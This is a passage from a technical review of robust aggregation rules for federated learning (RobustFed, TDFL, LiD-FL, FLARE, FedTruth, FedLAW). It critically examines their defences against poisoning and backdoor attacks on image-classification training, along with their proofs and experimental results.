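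| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 51.37 | 41.34 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 52.34 | 51.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 67.51 | 68.31 | 57.67 | 67.22 | 67.64 | 67.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 10.0 | 89.20 | 87.66 | 81.25 | 90.62 | 84.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Label flipping | 79.05 | 77.58 | 10.0 | 14.55 | 80.38 | 83.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noisy images | 89.25 | 89.20 | 84.78 | 84.09 | 87.74 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 11.35 | 98.18 | 97.43 | 91.35 | 98.21 | 98.34 |
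| MNIST | Label flipping | 94.58 | 97.80 | 11.35 | 11.40 | 95.56 | 96.34 |
| MNIST | Noisy images | 92.08 | 93.01 | 83.16 | 80.04 | 96.74 | 96.82 |

Without an attack, every method except Krum reached 68 to 71 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 91 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 99 per cent on MNIST.

Basic RobustFed, truth discovery without a filter or a history, did worse than the coordinate-wise median in all nine rows. Weighting clients by their distance from the consensus improved only on FedAvg, and only against Gaussian noise. With noisy images, it was slightly worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and 12 points worse on MNIST.

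RobustFed+ beat the median in six of nine rows. Its largest gain was 11 points, under label flipping on CIFAR-10, but there it beat FedAvg, which has no defence, by only one point. Its lead over FedAvg under label flipping was about as small on the other two data sets. RobustFed_t did better than RobustFed+ in six rows, but under Gaussian noise it was five to six points worse on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Tahmasebian and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report how much results varied between runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

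They also tested the trimmed mean, which fell to between 10 and 11 per cent under Gaussian noise on all three data sets. They set it to discard the two highest and two lowest values of each parameter, although there were three attackers. On about a quarter of the parameters, all three attackers' noise has the same sign, so one of the noisy values remains after trimming. The result is due more to this setting than to a weakness of the trimmed mean.

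The variants did better relative to other methods when the server drew ten clients at random each round from 100, of whom 30 were malicious. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, RobustFed+ reached 57.73 per cent, compared with 35.00 for the median and 10.0 for FedAvg. Krum did best against Gaussian noise on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Random selection also makes the attackers' share vary between rounds. About one round in seven includes at least five malicious clients, so the assumption that fewer than half are malicious can fail in some rounds even when it holds for the population.

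### Why the attackers looked reliable

RobustFed gave honest clients higher reliability than attackers under Gaussian noise and noisy images, as intended, but did the reverse under label flipping. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the attackers' updates were outliers large enough to dominate the combined update and pull it close to them. A score based on Euclidean distance then rated the attackers as more reliable.

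This account is incomplete. If seven honest clients send nearly the same update and three attackers send nearly the same different one, the plain mean lies three-tenths of the way from the honest group to the attackers, so it stays closer to the honest clients however extreme the attackers are. For the attackers to be closer to the mean, the honest updates would have to scatter much more widely than the attackers' own.

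Another possible cause is that the truth step in the pseudocode refers to the formula that updates the model, in which the weights do not add up to 1, instead of the weighted mean. Suppose seven honest clients send 1 for some parameter and three attackers send 2. The first estimate is 1.3, and with squared distances the honest clients each get a reliability of 3.15 and the attackers 1.46. A proper weighted mean would then move to 1.17, closer to the honest value. The unnormalised formula gives 3.08, which is larger than any value sent and closer to the attackers' value. On the next pass the attackers' reliability rises to 3.37 while the honest clients' falls to 2.05, and the attackers' reliability remains higher on every later pass.

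Such an error would favour clients whose updates are long and point in roughly the common direction. It would not favour Gaussian noise, which points in a random direction and stays far from the estimate even when the estimate is too long. This fits the pattern in the experiment but does not prove that the code contained the error.

Accuracy also fell further than misplaced trust can explain. The attackers changed the label of a single class, so a model that had learned their labels perfectly would still classify the other nine classes correctly. Yet RobustFed's accuracy dropped to 10.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is what random guessing achieves, and to 11.40 per cent on MNIST. Krum, which adopts one client's update unchanged, had a similar drop. Training must have broken down in these runs for some additional reason, so the figures are better evidence that the reliabilities can be inverted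 than of how much damage an inversion does.

### TDFL's filters

RobustFed+ removes clients only after scoring them against a consensus that the attackers helped form. TDFL, by Xu and colleagues, filters earlier. In rounds with an honest majority, it uses a truth discovery scheme that removes malicious updates and weights clients by their contribution. According to Ebron and colleagues, the scheme first clusters and clips the updates, much as FLAME does, and then runs truth discovery with the same exponential constraint as CRH.

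The order matters because truth discovery learns its weights from agreement. Clustering can remove a group of updates that point the wrong way before they influence the consensus. Clipping then limits the length of the remaining updates, so that none of them can move the first estimate far. Truth discovery then weights updates that are already fairly similar.

When at least half of the clients are malicious, TDFL uses a filter based on a maximum clique, which is the largest set of points in a network in which every pair is linked. Such filters usually link clients whose updates are similar, then keep the largest group in which every pair is linked. This is stricter than ordinary clustering, where a chain of intermediate updates can connect two clients whose own updates have little in common.

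Xu and colleagues compared TDFL with five other aggregation rules under five types of poisoning attack and concluded that it is practical and reasonably robust. Unlike FLTrust, TDFL needs no clean data on the server.

### What could identify an honest minority

No rule can find an honest minority from the updates alone. Suppose six clients send one update and four send another. The server receives the same ten vectors whether the six are honest or the four are, so a rule that picks the right group in one case picks the wrong one in the other. Choosing the maximum clique fails when the six are attackers, because their identical updates form the largest clique. For the same reason, the server needs some further assumption to decide whether to use TDFL's scheme for an honest majority or its scheme for a malicious majority.

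One possible assumption is the usual one, that attackers act independently. If they do not coordinate, even an honest minority can form the largest group that agrees. Experiments by Nguyen, Lim and colleagues show that this can work well. Their simpler method, IVAR, weights each client by the reciprocal of its estimated variance, with a lower limit on the variance so that no weight becomes infinite. In one test on MNIST, five honest clients faced five attackers who each sent an independent random vector. IVAR reached an accuracy of 90 per cent, compared with 80 for the coordinate-wise median and 49 for the plain average. The IBM researchers tried up to ten such attackers against the five honest clients, and their methods kept their advantage even when the attackers were in the majority. If the attackers had all sent the same vector, they would have had the advantage instead.

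Another option is to stop insisting on a single answer. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of candidates and guarantees only that at least one is good. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, brought this idea to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of q models and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model on its own data.
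2. It adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. Every client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data. Malicious clients vote as they like.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The server must know a lower bound on γ, the share of clients that are honest, and the list must contain at least 1/γ models, rounded down. With 40 per cent honest clients, two models are enough. In each vote, clients then choose among three candidates. If all honest clients choose the same one, it receives 40 per cent of the votes, and the attackers' 60 per cent is not enough to put both other candidates ahead of it. With 20 per cent honest clients, the list needs five models.

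Liu and colleagues prove that at least one model on the list converges toward the optimum, up to a remaining error. The proof assumes strongly convex and smooth losses, identically distributed data, limited noise in the gradients, and honest clients who can estimate losses accurately enough to vote well. Progress is slow when few clients are honest, because a round is sure to help only if the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest client. The chance of that is one in five with 40 per cent honest clients and two models, and one in 25 with 20 per cent honest clients and five models.

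In experiments with 35 clients, 60 per cent of them malicious, LiD-FL trained a neural network on handwritten characters to at least 71 per cent accuracy under each of six attacks. Every other method, including the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, fell to 1 per cent or less under at least one attack. This is not surprising, because those methods all need an honest majority. Under random Gaussian updates, limiting the length of the updates did better than LiD-FL, at 78 per cent. LiD-FL produces a list of models, and its figures are for the best model on the final list, which the researchers chose by testing every model on all clients' test data. In practice, each client would have to choose a model for itself.

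That choice lets LiD-FL get round the symmetry between the two groups. An honest client knows that its own data are genuine, even if the server does not, and can use them to reject a poisoned model. In effect, LiD-FL replaces FLTrust's clean data set on the server with many private ones. This suits a hospital that will use the model itself, but does not help an operator that must release one model to the public.

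In *MUDGUARD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also produce several models. They observe that when a majority of clients may be malicious, the size of a cluster no longer shows whether its members are honest. Their servers therefore group similar updates, combine each group separately and send each result only to the clients in that group. The servers don't have to decide which group is honest, because the attackers poison only their own model. Accuracy was on average about 0.8 points below that of FedAvg without attacks, and targeted attacks succeeded in at most about 5 per cent of cases. The method depends on the clustering to separate honest clients from attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client with different training data may be left out of the honest group and so lose the benefit of training with the others.

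### Reputation across rounds

A client's past behaviour gives the server evidence that a single round cannot. RobustFed_t uses only a few summary statistics of that behaviour. IVAR goes further by averaging each client's squared distance from the consensus over all the rounds it joined, so one round close to the consensus by chance has little effect on its weight.

Recent reputation schemes keep an explicit running score for each client. In *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), the score combines three measures: how closely an update's direction matches the client's earlier updates, how far the update is from the others in the same round, and how regularly the client participates and responds. The server leaves out clients with very low scores and weights the rest by score and data size. It also clips updates longer than the median and divides by the total weight, which avoids RobustFed's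 magnification.

A client's reputation starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a round of good behaviour and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one, so it takes three good rounds to make up for each detected attack. If the server detects every attack, a client that attacks in more than a quarter of its rounds loses reputation over time. The adaptive attackers in the experiments attacked in 30 per cent of rounds, just above that limit. A client that attacked in every fifth round would gain reputation on average. The printed algorithm may also discard a client's history faster than these rules suggest, because it recomputes the client's score from the three measures whenever the client is selected again.

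Younesi and colleagues removed one component of FLARE at a time to see how much each contributed. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average without the reputation decay and by 8.4 points without soft exclusion, which gives doubtful clients a reduced weight instead of rejecting them.

A client's history is less useful against attackers who look normal in every round. In an attack called ALIE, colluding clients estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates and send harmful ones that stay within that spread. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score for detecting malicious clients was 0.79 for label flipping but 0.29 for ALIE. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 0.89 to 0.23. These scores should be read with some caution, because Younesi and colleagues also report values between 0.86 and 0.96 for runs with no attack, which had no malicious clients to detect. But the models' losses also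 suggest that history is of limited use against ALIE. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 3.85 under ALIE and 1.49 without an attack.

A long record also does not reveal which clients are honest when they are in the minority. A client that has flipped the same labels since the first round is consistent with its own past, and if most clients do the same, it is also close to the others. FLARE therefore assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It also assumes that clients cannot forge identities, because otherwise an attacker could register again after every detected attack and restart with a score of 0.5.

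## FedTruth, a general weighting rule for client updates

RobustFed and TDFL both adopted CRH's logarithmic weights. FedTruth, by Ebron and colleagues, instead lets the operator choose the function that turns a client's distance from the consensus into a weight, and it requires the weights to add up to 1. The server needs no clean data and doesn't exclude any clients. The method assumes that attackers control at most half of the clients in a round. The attackers may collude and may know everything the system shares, but they cannot access honest clients' devices or data.

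### The objective and the loop

Let δ(k) be the update from client k, x the estimated truth, and d(k) the distance between them. FedTruth's stated aim is to choose x and a number p(k) for each client so as to minimise

Σ(over clients k) g(p(k)) · d(k), subject to Σ p(k) = 1

Ebron and colleagues call p(k) the client's "performance", although a larger value means a less reliable client. The coefficient function g decreases as p grows, so distant clients get small weights. The server runs this loop in every round:

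1. Start with x equal to the FedAvg result or the plain average of the updates.
2. Weight step: compute each client's share of the total distance, p(k) = d(k) / Σ d, and then its weight, a(k) = g(p(k)) / Σ g(p).
3. Truth step: set x to the weighted mean, Σ a(k) · δ(k).
4. Repeat until the process converges (the threshold in the experiments was 10⁻⁶), and then use x to update the global model.

Ebron and colleagues suggest two coefficient functions, g(p) = −log p and g(p) = 1/p. The difference between them grows with the number of clients. Suppose one client is ten times as far from the estimated truth as each of the others. Its weight, as a fraction of another client's weight, is:

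| Coefficient function | 10 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| −log p | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 1/p | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 1/p, a client's weight depends only on how far away it is compared with the others, while with −log p it also depends on how many clients take part. Every share of the total shrinks as clients join, and the logarithms of small numbers differ by proportionally less, so the logarithmic rule penalises outliers more heavily with ten clients than with a thousand.

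### What FedTruth changes in RobustFed and TDFL

FedTruth addresses both objections that Ebron and colleagues raised against RobustFed, the method of Tahmasebian and colleagues. Dividing by Σ g(p) stops the weights from magnifying the combined update. Because x itself is the combined update, the server always applies a client's weight in the round that produced it. The amount of data a client reports can affect only the starting point, and only if FedTruth uses FedAvg to set it.

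Unlike Xu and colleagues' TDFL, FedTruth does not cluster or clip the updates first. Ebron and colleagues think clipping harms honest clients with unusual data, whose updates may be long because of that data.

FedTruth differs less from CRH than these changes suggest. Ebron and colleagues present the linear constraint, Σ p(k) = 1, as part of their contribution. If g(p) = −log p, substituting r(k) = −ln p(k) turns this into CRH's constraint, Σ exp(−r(k)) = 1, and FedTruth's weights are RobustFed's reliabilities divided by their total. Choosing g(p) = 1/p departs further from CRH and returns to the reciprocal weights of iterative filtering, but uses the distance instead of its square.

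A few extreme updates can also move FedTruth's first estimate under both suggested starting points, the FedAvg result and the plain average. A different starting point could have avoided this weakness.

### Whether the loop minimises the objective

The weight step should pick the values of p that minimise the objective while x stays fixed. Ebron and colleagues derive the condition for this with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

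g′(p(k)) · d(k) + λ = 0

If g(p) = −log p, then g′(p) = −1/p, so p(k) = d(k)/λ. The optimal p(k) is proportional to the distance d(k), as in the loop.

For g(p) = 1/p, the derivative is −1/p², so p(k)² = d(k)/λ, and p should be proportional to the square root of the distance. The loop instead makes p proportional to the distance itself. For two clients at distances 1 and 4, the optimal values of p are 1/3 and 2/3, which give an objective of 3 + 6 = 9. The loop sets them to 1/5 and 4/5, which gives 5 + 5 = 10. Setting both to 1/2 gives 2 + 8 = 10. With g = 1/p, the loop's choice of p always gives the same objective as equal values, which is the number of clients times the total distance.

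The optimal p would also make the weights more equal. In the earlier example, the distant client would have 0.32 times the weight of another client instead of 0.10. −log p is the only coefficient function, up to a scaling factor and an added constant, for which the printed weight step is optimal for all distances.

FedTruth's truth step has the same mismatch as RobustFed's. For the plain Euclidean distance, which the paper lists, the truth step should use the weighted geometric median, but FedTruth uses the weighted mean. For cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), it should scale all updates to the same length before averaging them, but FedTruth averages them at their original lengths.

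So the two steps minimise the printed objective exactly when g is −log p and the distance is squared, and that combination is CRH with rescaled weights. The loop with g = 1/p and Euclidean distance is a standard way to compute the geometric median, but it does not follow from that objective.

Ebron and colleagues state that any decreasing, differentiable g guarantees convexity and convergence. A counterexample is g(p) = 1 − p. Its derivative is −1 everywhere, so the Lagrange condition would require every client to be equally far from x. With this g, the objective is lowest when the farthest client has p = 1, and therefore no weight, while all the others count equally, but the printed weight step does not produce this result.

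Even the two recommended functions do not make the whole problem convex. When two clients disagree, the objective (with p at its best values) is lower at either client's update than halfway between them, as in the example of the two thermometers. Ebron and colleagues found that the loop settled after an average of 5.2 passes per round on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10, but this does not show that the estimates reached a minimum.

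### The resilience theorem

Ebron and colleagues also claim a guarantee against malicious updates. They use a definition by Farhadkhani and colleagues called resilient averaging. Take any n updates, of which up to f may be malicious. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient if, for every group S of n − f updates, its output satisfies

distance from the output to the average of S ≤ λ · (largest distance between two updates in S)

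One of the possible groups S consists entirely of honest clients, so a resilient rule's output stays within a fixed multiple of their spread, whatever the attackers send. According to the theorem, FedTruth is (f, 1)-resilient whenever f is less than n/2.

The proof starts from the fact that FedTruth outputs a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The distance from the output to the average of S is therefore at most the largest distance between a member of S and any of the n updates. That bound is correct, but the n updates include the malicious ones. The proof then replaces it with the largest distance between two members of S, on the grounds that S is an arbitrary group. This step is invalid because an attacker can send an update as far from S as it likes.

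The argument does not depend on how FedTruth sets its weights, so if it worked, it would also prove that the plain mean is resilient. It would prove this for any number of attackers, because it never uses the condition that f is less than n/2. Three updates of 0, 0 and R give a counterexample. With f = 1, let S be the two zeros. Their spread is zero, so a resilient rule must output exactly 0, but the plain mean is R/3.

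The theorem is false for FedTruth as well. If three honest clients send 0 and two attackers send R, with f = 2, a resilient rule must again output 0. When g is −log p and the estimated truth is R/4, each honest client accounts for 1/9 of the total distance and each attacker for 1/3. An honest client therefore gets twice the weight of an attacker (ln 9 to ln 3), and the weighted mean is again R/4. Starting from the plain average, the loop converges to this point, and the error grows in proportion to R.

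With g = 1/p the same five updates do lead to 0, but the theorem's constant of 1 is still too small when nearly half of the clients are attackers. Suppose five honest updates lie at each end of a line segment of length 1, and nine attackers all send the same point, far out on its perpendicular bisector. The geometric median is then 1.03 from the honest average, which is more than the honest spread of 1.

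The paper also considers an attacker who designs a malicious update to be as far from the consensus as an honest one. Ebron and colleagues argue that this works only against a fixed and known reference point, whereas FedTruth's estimate changes with every pass. This is weak protection because the loop is deterministic, so an attacker who can estimate the honest updates can run it in advance, much as the attacker in the sensor networks predicted the plain average. The experiments did not include an attack optimised against FedTruth.

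### Boosted and noisy updates

Ebron and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, usually for 100 rounds, and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Each round used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and the server chose both the clients and the attackers at random. Each client drew 80 per cent of its data from one "primary" label. The baselines were FedAvg, Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME.

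In the boosting attack, malicious clients multiplied their updates by ten. On MNIST, three attackers stopped FedAvg and the trimmed mean from converging but had no visible effect on FedTruth. With four attackers, FedTruth and the median learned more slowly but reached 80 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds. Krum, FLTrust and FLAME were more robust than FedTruth on this data set, as they were unaffected by any number of attackers tested.

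FedTruth did better on CIFAR-10, which has harder images. After 1,000 rounds, its accuracy was about 60 per cent or higher with one to four attackers. The accuracy of median aggregation fell from over 50 per cent with one attacker to about 30 per cent with three and 1 per cent with four. FLTrust and Krum both finished just under 40 per cent with four attackers.

The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to interpret. With a single attacker, FedTruth and the median finished above 75 per cent accuracy, while Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and the trimmed mean all finished below 50. One boosted update among ten should not defeat Krum, which adopts a single update from the middle of the group. The strong label skew may partly explain Krum's low accuracy, since it means Krum trains on little more than one label per round. With two or more attackers, FedTruth still converged but the median did not.

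Some of the accuracy figures are puzzling. FedAvg ended at 0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and below 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, although a model that gives the same answer for every image would score about 10 per cent on a balanced test with ten classes. Ebron and colleagues also report a final accuracy of 100 per cent on MNIST for some runs under attack. They do not say how much the results varied between runs, so large differences between methods are more reliable than the exact figures.

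In the second attack, three clients added Gaussian noise to their models. FedTruth matched FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST. This shows only that both methods suppressed the noise well enough to train the model, though Ebron and colleagues take it as evidence that FedTruth finds the true update without clean data. On Fashion-MNIST, FedTruth and FLTrust finished above 65 per cent, compared with 45 to 60 per cent for the median, Krum, FLAME and FedAvg, and 40 per cent for the trimmed mean. When the attackers also boosted the noisy updates, FedTruth's accuracy dropped to 40 per cent between rounds 30 and 60 and then recovered.

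### The effect of label skew

Ebron and colleagues repeated the boosting attack on MNIST with three attackers, varying the share of each client's data that came from its primary label. They report results for 10, 50, 80 and 95 per cent. Because there are ten labels, the clients' data are nearly alike at 10 per cent, while at 95 per cent each client's data are almost all from one digit.

FedTruth got worse as the skew increased. At 95 per cent skew, its accuracy fell and training slowed. Ebron and colleagues explain that this happens because some honest clients perform poorly, which leads to a bad estimate of the truth. Of the other methods, only FLTrust did better at that level. They also write that FedTruth reaches a top accuracy after 100 rounds at every level of skew, which is hard to reconcile with the drop at 95 per cent.

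The main argument for FedTruth is that a small weight preserves some of an unusual client's contribution. Overall accuracy cannot confirm this, because it does not separate common data from rare data. A direct test would compare the final models on the labels that few clients hold.

### Backdoors and the choice of distance function

The backdoor experiments used MNIST with three attackers among ten clients and three types of attack:

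- In the distributed backdoor attack, the attackers split a trigger pattern into pieces, and each trains on images that contain its own piece.
- In the edge-case attack, they add unusual examples of a chosen digit to their training data. The extra images came from ARDIS, a collection of handwritten digits from Swedish church records.
- The attack called PGD (projected gradient descent) altered training images by small steps with a standard software library. The backdoor attack that originally had this name instead keeps the attacker's model within a small distance of the global model. The full version of the paper defines it that way in an appendix, but the experiments do not appear to have tested it.

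Some runs added boosting by a factor of 10/3. Others used "constrain-and-scale", in which each attacker averages a poisoned model with an honestly trained one and then boosts the result.

FedTruth performed well in most of these tests. Under the distributed attack without boosting, it was the only method that both learned the digits and removed the backdoor, which then worked on fewer than 5 per cent of the targeted images. Krum and FLAME failed to learn the main task. Its worst result came under the edge-case attack with boosting, where the backdoor worked about 60 per cent of the time under FedTruth, compared with slightly over 25 per cent under FedAvg, which has no defence.

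For these runs Ebron and colleagues used cosine distance, because it had given the best results in most of the backdoor tests. It would have been useless against the boosting and noise attacks described earlier. The full version of the paper compares the distances on MNIST. For the first three rows below, higher is better, and for the rest, lower is better:

| Attack | Measure | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
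|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold boosting | Accuracy | 100% | Ineffective |
| Gaussian noise | Accuracy | Over 90% | Below 5% |
| Gaussian noise, boosted | Accuracy | Over 90% | About 5% |
| Distributed backdoor | Backdoor success | 100% | Below 5% |
| PGD | Backdoor success | Near 100% | Below 5% |
| PGD, boosted | Backdoor success | Near 100% | Below 5% |
| PGD, constrain-and-scale | Backdoor success | Below 5% | Below 5% |
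| Edge case | Backdoor success | Below 15% | Below 15% |
| Edge case, boosted | Backdoor success | 20% | 60% |
| Edge case, constrain-and-scale | Backdoor success | About 60% | 30% |

Neither distance works against every attack. The good results therefore come from two versions of FedTruth, and an operator would have to know which attack to expect to choose between them. The shorter, published paper does not make this clear. It describes the backdoor results for Euclidean distance under the distributed attack as good, but the full version reports a backdoor success rate of 100 per cent.

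Cosine distance fails against boosting partly because multiplying an update by ten does not change its direction. An attacker who does this keeps the same weight but contributes ten times as much to the mean. The attacker can even gain weight when honest updates differ from each other. In an extreme case, ten clients send updates at right angles to one another, and the attacker's is ten times as long as each of the others. The plain average then points almost the same way as the attacker's update, and with g = 1/p, the first weight step gives the attacker 70 per cent of the total weight.

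The same mechanism can explain the failure against Gaussian noise. If the noise is much larger than the update, the noisy update points in an essentially random direction, although Ebron and colleagues suggest that noise changes an update's angle only slightly. Three long random vectors would dominate the average of ten updates, so each would be closer in angle to that average than the honest updates are.

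FLTrust's rescaling and TDFL's clipping both guard against this by limiting the length of updates. FedTruth with cosine distance has no such limit.

How sharply a distance separates clients also matters. Ebron and colleagues tried angular distance, which is the angle divided by π and ranks clients in the same order as cosine distance. Yet the backdoor still succeeded 60 per cent of the time under the distributed attack and nearly 100 per cent of the time under PGD with constrain-and-scale. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. If g is 1/p, a client at twice the angle of another therefore gets a quarter of the other's weight under cosine distance, compared with half under angular distance. That difference may have been enough to suppress the attackers, although the paper does not test this explanation.

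An equal mixture of Euclidean and angular distance did not combine their strengths. Accuracy reached only 60 per cent under boosting, and the distributed backdoor succeeded every time. Angular distance never exceeds 1, while Euclidean distance depends on the length of the updates, so the two can affect the weights unequally even though the formula gives them equal shares.

Neither version of the paper states which coefficient function the experiments used. The best clue is a later study by the same group, described below, which used Euclidean distance with g = 1/p. If the earlier experiments did too, their Euclidean results are in effect results for the geometric median and provide no evidence about the logarithmic rule that FedTruth shares with CRH.

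### Layer-by-layer weights and running time

FedTruth normally treats a client's whole update as one report and gives the client a single weight. In FedTruth-layer, the server runs the loop separately on each layer of the neural network, so a client may have a high weight in one layer and a low weight in another. This could help against an attacker who changes only a small layer, since the change would barely affect the distance between two complete models.

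Ebron and colleagues expected FedTruth-layer to be more sensitive to subtle attacks and to do best when attackers are few. They write that the boosting results on Fashion-MNIST support this, but with a single attacker FedTruth-layer finished below 50 per cent and plain FedTruth above 75 per cent. The two versions performed similarly in most other tests. Under the edge-case attack with constrain-and-scale, the backdoor worked about 30 per cent of the time with FedTruth-layer and under 10 per cent with plain FedTruth.

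The extra loops make FedTruth-layer slower. On ResNet-18, it needed 149 passes in total per round and took 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for plain FedTruth. Training to produce one update took less than a second on average, so combining the updates layer by layer took longer than training.

The next table gives the average time in seconds to combine one round of MNIST updates:

| Clients | FedAvg | Median | FLTrust | FedTruth | FedTruth-layer | FLAME | Krum |
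|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.107 | 0.777 | 0.194 | 4.06 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.173 | 0.313 | 0.518 | 3.498 | 8.813 | 824.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.554 | 2.849 | 3.468 | 4.903 | 29.88 | 824.5 | 83,172 |

With 1,000 clients, FedTruth was about 168 times as fast as FLAME. In each pass, FedTruth compares every update with one estimate, whereas FLAME and Krum compare every pair of updates. With ten times as many clients, FLAME and Krum therefore make about a hundred times as many comparisons. The median and FLTrust were still faster than FedTruth.

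The figures for Krum are doubtful. In another timing test in the full version, Krum took 0.07 seconds with ten clients on the same data set, not 4.06. Ebron and colleagues also describe each figure as an average over 100 rounds, which would have taken 96 days for Krum with 1,000 clients.

A more basic limitation is that the server has to read every client's update to measure its distance from the consensus, and an update can reveal information about the client's data. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Ebron, 2025) addresses this with a proposed version called PriFedTruth. The server would share the computation with a second party, a broker, and use an encryption scheme that allows encrypted numbers to be added without decrypting them.

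### Scoring what each client contributed

The organizers of a federated project may want to pay clients according to what they contribute, or invite back only the useful ones. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* uses FedTruth to measure contributions in a method called FRECA. FRECA gives each client two scores. One is the client's weight a(k) when the loop ends. The other, the "net contribution", is meant to account for both the weight and the distance.

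To compute the net contribution, the server first finds each client's share of the remaining objective:

ℓ(k) = g(p(k)) · d(k) / Σ g(p) · d

It then makes the contributions inversely proportional to these shares and scales them to add up to 1. For example, four clients with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have contributions of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12.

This score is the same for every client under the researchers' settings. They used g = 1/p, and the loop sets p(k) to d(k) divided by the total distance, so g(p(k)) times d(k) always equals the total distance. With eight clients, each one therefore contributes exactly an eighth, whether it is honest or malicious.

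Some of the results fit this calculation. When one of eight clients amplified its model parameters, for example by a factor of ten, its net contribution was about the same as everyone else's. The researchers say this happened because FedTruth diluted the attack. But with two or three attackers on Fashion-MNIST, the attackers' net contributions were clearly lower than the honest clients'. Under the printed formulas, this cannot happen once the loop has converged, so the program must have computed something slightly different or stopped early.

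When clients' data was identically distributed, FedTruth gave attackers weights close to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers also received lower weights than honest clients, but the gap was smaller. The researchers compared these weights with two established measures, leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Leave-one-out is the change in the model's accuracy when the server removes one client. The Shapley value averages a client's effect on accuracy over all the groups it could join.

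Neither the Shapley value nor leave-one-out identified a single attacker, and with two or three attackers on Fashion-MNIST, both gave the attackers higher scores than honest clients. The comparison favours FRECA because the scores came from models that already used FedTruth's weights, which had removed much of the damage the other two measures would have detected. In a repeat with FedAvg on MNIST, the Shapley value was slightly lower for the attacker, but leave-one-out still did not detect it.

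FRECA is also much faster, taking 1.5 seconds per round compared with 18 for leave-one-out and 292 for the Shapley value, and it needs no validation data. With eight clients, computing the Shapley value requires testing the accuracy of up to 255 groups, and each additional client doubles that number.

A low weight is a less convincing measure of an honest client's contribution. In one experiment without attackers, six clients had images of one label each and two had images of two labels each, with the same number of images per label. The clients with two labels had twice as much data and covered more of the task, yet they received relatively low weights. The researchers count this as successfully identifying outliers. Paying clients by these weights would have given the two with the most data less than the others.

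## FedLAW, which learns client weights from training loss

FedTruth weights a client by its distance from the consensus, so an honest client can receive less weight merely because its data are unusual. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) instead use training loss in FedLAW, the method they present in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. Each client reports its loss and gradient, and the server chooses the client weights together with the model. The model itself replaces the combined update as the shared estimate. They designed FedLAW for a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks, that take part in every round.

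### The objective and the limits on the weights

Let θ be the model's parameters, f(k) the loss of client k on its own data, and a(k) the client's weight. FedLAW tries to minimise

Σ(over clients k) a(k) · f(k)(θ)

under three conditions:

- The weights are not negative and add up to 1.
- No weight exceeds a cap t.
- At most s of the n clients have a weight above zero.

This has the same form as CRH's objective, source weight times loss. CRH needed its exponential constraint to stop one source from taking all the weight, and the cap t does that here. Since the weights add up to 1 and none can exceed t, at least 1/t clients must have nonzero weight, so s·t must be at least 1.

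If t is exactly 1/s, the s clients that the server keeps all get equal weights, so it can only choose which clients to keep. In experiments, Parsa and colleagues set s to the true number of honest clients and t to 1/(s − 10). With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, s is 120 and t is 1/110, which is 9 per cent above an equal share of 1/120. These settings leave little room for FedLAW to rebalance the honest clients when some labels are scarce among them, which Parsa and colleagues argue it can do.

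### The two steps

Plain coordinate descent would update the model with the weights fixed, then give the largest allowed weights to the clients with the lowest losses. Parsa and colleagues tried this and found it slow to exclude attackers who train on clean data and report their true loss but reverse the sign of their gradient, because the losses of such attackers look normal.

FedLAW's weight step therefore looks one update ahead. It seeks weights that give a low weighted loss after the model has moved in the direction those weights imply. A group of clients does well if its combined gradient lowers the group's own losses. One round runs as follows:

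1. The server sends θ, and each client returns its gradient g(k).
2. The server makes a trial update with the old weights, θ′ = θ − α · Σ a(k)·g(k), where α is the step size, and sends θ′ to the clients.
3. Each client returns its loss at θ′ and a new gradient g′(k).
4. Weight step: the server gives each client the score h(k) = a(k) + αβ · ⟨g(k), Σ a(j)·g′(j)⟩ − β · f(k)(θ′). Here β is the step size for the weights, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The server keeps the s highest scores, sets the others to zero, and replaces the kept scores with the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints.
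5. Truth step: the server goes back to θ and applies the gradients g(k) with the new weights.

Each client's score is its old weight minus β times the derivative of the look-ahead loss with respect to that weight. The score is higher when the client's loss is low and when its gradient agrees with the group's.

Each round needs two exchanges with the clients instead of one. To limit the extra communication, Parsa and colleagues updated the weights only in the first 20 rounds and then froze them. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds and attacks afterwards would keep its weight. They suggest continuing or repeating the weight updates if late attacks are a concern.

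### What the loss changes for an unusual client

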